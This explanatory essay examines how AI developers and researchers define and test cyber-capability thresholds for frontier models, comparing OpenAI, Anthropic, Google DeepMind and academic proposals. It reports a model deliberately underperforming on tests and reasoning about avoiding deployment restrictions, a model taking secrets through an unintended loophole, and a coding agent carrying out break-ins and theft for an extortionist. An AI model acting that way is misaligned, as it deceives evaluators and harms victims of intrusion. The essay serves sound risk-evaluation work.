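In April 2026, five months before Astra's release, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards redirected some requests to a weaker model.

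Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public after adding protections it considered good enough. Fable 5 was in the same class as the model defenders had received about two months earlier, so a general release evidently did not require a change in capability. OpenAI reached a similar arrangement with Astra, in which the public gets a capable model with its strongest cyber abilities blocked and approved defenders get more. However, OpenAI released the restricted public version first and planned to widen defenders' access afterwards.

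On the evidence available in April, Mythos Preview would probably not have met the operation condition of OpenAI's Critical threshold, because its completed runs of The Last Ones were on a weakly defended network. The exploit condition is harder to judge. It requires both finding and exploiting flaws, and Epoch AI's review found clearer progress in exploiting them than in finding them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as the first version of Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, and OpenAI launched it without a Critical rating. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore made different decisions about models of similar measured skill, and no test score explains the difference. Anthropic may have had private results that worried it more, or it may have been more cautious.

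A written threshold makes such decisions easier to check. OpenAI published its definition of Critical more than a year before applying it to Astra, so outsiders can compare the evidence with it and object that two hardened systems are not "many". Anthropic's policy has no cyber definition, so outsiders can't check its decision on Mythos Preview in the same way. Anthropic's approach let it act on a model that might have fallen short of a formal threshold, but it would also let the company release a more dangerous model without breaking any written rule about cyberattacks.

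## How should test results count towards a threshold?

Developers define thresholds by what a model can do or how much it helps an attacker, but evaluators produce scores. Someone therefore has to decide which scores show that a model has crossed a threshold and which show that it hasn't.

### Showing that an ability is present or absent

Showing that a model has an ability is easier than showing that it lacks one. An agent that copies Harrow Tiles' customer records without help or cheating has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a more suitable task. AISI therefore took Claude Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones as proof that it was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks, but drew no such firm conclusion from its failure on Cooling Tower.

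Evaluators have to check how an agent succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two scenarios in which the model obtained secrets from a logging service that the designers had left exposed by mistake. When OpenAI closed the gap and reran both scenarios, the model solved one as intended and failed the other.

Proving absence takes much more work. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, explain how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs starts with the easiest harmful thing a model might do, such as helping someone with no technical training to find weaknesses as well as an apprentice could. If the model can't manage that, it probably can't do anything worse. The developer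 then has to show that:

- the test tasks predict performance in real attacks;
- the pass mark reflects a real difference in skill, ideally because people of known ability have taken the same test;
- the evaluators tried hard to bring out the model's best performance, an effort known as elicitation;
- independent reviewers have checked the results and the transcripts.

A score of zero proves little if any of these is missing. Goemans and colleagues warn, for example, that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on. Their argument also covers only familiar kinds of attack. For new kinds, they would rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline, which can't work for a model people have already downloaded.

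They also considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024, but that assumption is less safe for newer models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Those weren't cyber tests, but the findings make it harder to assume that a model that fails a cyber test lacks the ability to pass it.

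GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had set pass marks on three tests: a capture-the-flag set, CVE-Bench and its own cyber range. It considered passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so failing any one of them was enough to rule a model out. Earlier models had each missed at least one mark, and OpenAI judged them to be below the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High and applied the safeguards as a precaution, even though the model had solved nothing on Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

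This is a cautious way to treat a model that passes every test, but for any other model it relies on failures, which are weaker evidence. OpenAI says the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency, which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on that test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (three at each of 34 challenges). OpenAI considered other evidence too, but if CVE-Bench decided the matter, slightly better luck could have changed the earlier model's rating.

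### When every new model passes

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at completing the Harrow intrusion, and three successive models complete it in every run. The earliest may be barely capable of it, while the latest may be able to take over a bank, but their identical scores can't show which of them needs stronger protections. The later models may finish faster or more cheaply, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, but that doesn't show that they could complete a harder intrusion.

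The test is still useful for weaker models, such as open-weight models that have not yet passed it. An evaluator needs harder tests to measure how far the leading models exceed the threshold.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose several thresholds of increasing difficulty for all developers. The lowest is completing the cyber range The Last Ones, and the higher ones cover finding new flaws and breaking into hardened networks without help. They rejected Cybench as an indicator because models already scored about 93% on it. They preferred The Last Ones, but within weeks of their paper the best models were nearly too capable for it as well. The range can still show that a model has crossed the lowest threshold, but it will soon be too easy to measure how far beyond that threshold the model is.

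### Google DeepMind's cost-based framework

A model can also help an attacker without completing any task. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind examine at which stages of an attack AI lowers the attacker's costs.

They began with more than 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, and combined these with records of past attacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of zero-days. One main source was known hacking groups' use of Google's own Gemini models, so the cases may not represent what attackers do with other models.

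They then looked for bottlenecks, which they define as stages that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 famous attacks, including the Equifax breach. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of middling skill would do the work without AI. They estimated the days of work and the direct expenses for each stage, and the researchers priced the work at $500,000 a year. The stages are those of the kill chain:

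| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the tools) | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

Finally, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges that exercise the skills needed at the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on evading detection and similar skills, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting weaknesses. They concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets. They proposed a "cost differential score" for each model, but published success rates and a chart of possible savings instead of a score.

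#### Compared with end-to-end completion

The two approaches can give different results for the same model. A model that builds excellent attack tools but can't find its way around a network would finish no runs on a range. Yet in an attack with the average costs above, it could cut a skilled team's costs by up to 36%, enough for the team to afford about 1.6 times as many attacks.

However, the savings from any one stage are limited. To make the same attack ten times cheaper, a model would have to do all the work of the five most expensive stages. It would then be carrying out most of the attack, and its ability to connect the stages would matter a great deal. Separate challenges for each skill mostly don't measure that ability. A few of the 50 challenges simulate networks, but the model could run only 30 commands in each, which leaves little room for a long plan.

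The cost estimates also assume an attacker who could carry out the attack on Harrow without a model. The 36% saving from having a model build the tools doesn't help someone who lacks that skill, because they still can't do the rest of the attack. An agent that completes the whole attack would make it possible for them. Cost per stage is therefore a better measure of how much a model helps skilled attackers, while end-to-end completion is a better measure of how much it helps novices.

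### Should success on an undefended network trigger protections?

Anterola and colleagues propose that any model that completes The Last Ones should trigger stronger safeguards, whichever company made it. The test would use a fixed scaffold, a fixed number of runs and 100 million tokens per run. No model released before 2026 had completed the range, so they see the first completion as a real change in ability. They also think a threshold of any success at all is harder to dispute than a success rate of, say, 5%. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which their developers treated differently, would both have met the threshold in April.

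One rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to stop one lucky run from deciding the result. It fails because a single success always raises the lower end above zero. For one success in ten runs, the lower end is about 0.25%. A model that finishes 5% of its runs would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and a 79% chance in thirty. Requiring the same number of runs from every company treats them equally but leaves the result just as dependent on luck.

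The main objection is that an undefended network is too easy. OpenAI says its range lacks the monitoring and clutter of a real network, which is one reason it doesn't treat passing as proof of High capability. One of its scenarios locks out an agent that sets off too many defences, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it. OpenAI's Fouad Matin said in December 2025 that relentless trial and error "would be caught pretty easily" in any defended environment (GRC Report, *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Threat as Next-Generation Models Advance*). Meta's threshold requires an agent to take over a company network that follows best practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that several developers stress well-protected targets, but that there is little agreement on what good protection means.

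The usual reply is that many real organisations are poorly defended. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion in damage a year. They multiply the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage each one does, but most of these inputs are their own assumptions, and the calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and simple malware, which The Last Ones doesn't test. The estimate is therefore weak support for using The Last Ones as the trigger, and Anterola and colleagues say their proposal doesn't depend on the estimate.

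Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear which protections a test result would trigger. Success on an undefended network is a good reason to monitor users and restrict risky requests, because attackers do target small companies like Harrow, but it is a poor reason to halt development under a threshold written for hardened targets. OpenAI's practice is close to this position, since it applied High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex based largely on tests without active defenders.

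The timing of tests matters most for open-weight models. Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, so it would have crossed the proposed threshold, but its developer can't monitor people who run their own copies. Monitoring is useful only if the developer tests the model before publishing the weights and is prepared to withhold them.

### Can a single skill be enough?

A skilled intruder who already knows how to get from Harrow's web server to its database may need only one thing from a model, such as an exploit for the shop's software. In that case, the model's inability to plan would offer no protection. OpenAI's thresholds allow for this, since a model can reach them either by finding and exploiting flaws or by running whole attacks. Amazon's threshold concerns only finding and exploiting valuable new flaws. Google DeepMind's cost estimates support counting such a skill on its own, because building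 the tools was the most expensive stage on average.

OpenAI has also given a reason to look for several skills together. Its review of past cyber incidents that involved severe harm found that all of them had required advanced exploits, an attack automated from start to finish, and consistent performance, so GPT-5.3-Codex had to pass a test of each. But a model doesn't have to supply all three skills, because a group that already has two needs only the third from the model.

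It is harder to tell how many people could supply the plan. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month of 2025. The person set the agent's preferences and gave it a cover story, and the agent did much of the scanning, break-ins and theft. A novice's contribution can evidently be modest. However, the agent also did much of the chaining itself, so the case doesn't show that a novice could manage with a model that has only one skill.

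An agent's skill at individual steps of an intrusion is enough to justify protections against capable groups. Its ability to chain those steps together determines how many other people become dangerous. Most developers' frameworks concentrate on less skilled attackers, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and barely cover well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the greatest harm. A framework that counted only completed attacks would make this gap worse.

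Anterola and colleagues set separate thresholds for finding software flaws and for breaking into hardened networks. They cite TitanCA, a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. They count this as crossing the threshold for finding flaws but not the one for breaking into networks.

### Should a rating describe the raw model or the model with safeguards?

Suppose a model completes the Harrow intrusion in 80% of runs with its safeguards off and 2% with them on. The 2% rate applies to the public version, and the 80% rate to a stolen copy or one whose filters a user has bypassed.

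Using the lower figure to decide whether the model needs safeguards is self-defeating. The model would fall below the threshold because of its safeguards, so the developer would be free to remove them, which would push the model back over. A threshold that triggers safeguards therefore has to apply to the model without them.

Google and OpenAI both work roughly this way. Google assesses "inherent risk", meaning the risk without mitigations, and then the "residual risk" that remains once they are in place. OpenAI rates the model's capability and then judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Its published exploit results for GPT-6 Astra come from the version for approved defenders, OpenAI notes, and not from the one most people use. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it also counts refusals as successes, so that a model can't get a lower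 rating by declining to answer. (It explains this in connection with its biology tests.)

The argument for rating the whole system is that the public doesn't use the raw model. Anterola and colleagues argue that the same model could be unacceptable as a public service but acceptable if only vetted users had access. They estimate that to keep the added damage from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve this. To check whether safeguards do, an auditor would need data on how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users evade the monitors, and how well the developer protects accounts and weights.

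Jackson and colleagues also object to thresholds that rest only on capability tests. They would combine the evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that an analyst updates as new information arrives. For Harrow, the network might link the agent's test score, the chance that a filter stops it, and the number of attackers interested in small shops. Their worked example is phishing, so nobody yet knows how well the method would handle a multi-step intrusion.

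These arguments justify publishing a second judgement about the safeguarded system, but not replacing the first. Readers could still wrongly take a bare label such as "Critical" to mean that every user has access to the rated ability, so the developer needs to say which version it tested.

### Safety margins and retesting

A developer that waits for clear proof may discover that its model crossed a threshold months ago. Google's alert thresholds are meant to prevent this by flagging a model that might reach the full threshold before its next assessment. Google reported in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, quoted by ConductAtlas, that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the full one, and that Google was continuing to apply mitigations.

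The margin has to cover progress between tests. AISI estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows about 2.4-fold in six months. The margin also has to cover stronger elicitation by attackers, who, as Goemans and colleagues point out, may have better data or methods than the evaluators.

Google may test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the existing margin. It may also change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the full threshold is still far away. This is sensible if the original one was badly placed, but it also lets Google move an alert threshold that its own model has just crossed. Publishing the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change would let outsiders judge whether it was justified.

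Later versions of a model can need testing too, as the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview showed. Google screens later versions using general benchmarks and other information about the model. It repeats the full assessment if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering it safe. Screening saves effort, but general benchmarks could miss an improvement confined to cyberattacks. Google says it may also run shorter versions of its risk tests, which would be more likely to detect that kind of improvement.

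According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), British nuclear regulation introduced the formal safety case in 1965, and engineers maintain it from the start of development until the system is retired. Applied to AI, this would mean revisiting the safety case when somebody publishes a better scaffold, even if the model hadn't changed.

### Outside evaluators and reporting

Developers choose the tests, run many of them and decide what the results mean, so most proposals call for some outside checking. When OpenAI announced in August that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, it promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing. Google says only that it may involve outsiders where appropriate.

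Outsiders with access to the cyber range and the model could already check whether the model crosses the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, but nobody could enforce it. California's law, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a shared industry standard.

Critics also want developers to connect their thresholds to particular tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy at the time a score of 25% for how well it defined its thresholds in numbers, and argued that risk indicators should match the tests a developer actually runs. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

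Researchers disagree about whether risk thresholds should be quantitative. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds that allow for uncertainty. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit because they think a number would make it look more rigorous than anyone can yet make it. Google similarly calls its estimates of harm from chemical and biological attacks "highly uncertain".

A developer can publish the pass mark for a test without knowing how much harm a pass implies. Anterola and colleagues recommend fixing the number of runs, the scaffold and the token budget in advance, and reporting results with an interval. OpenAI named the three tests behind its first High rating and published the models' scores, but not the pass marks, so readers can't tell whether the three attempts on CVE-Bench changed the rating.
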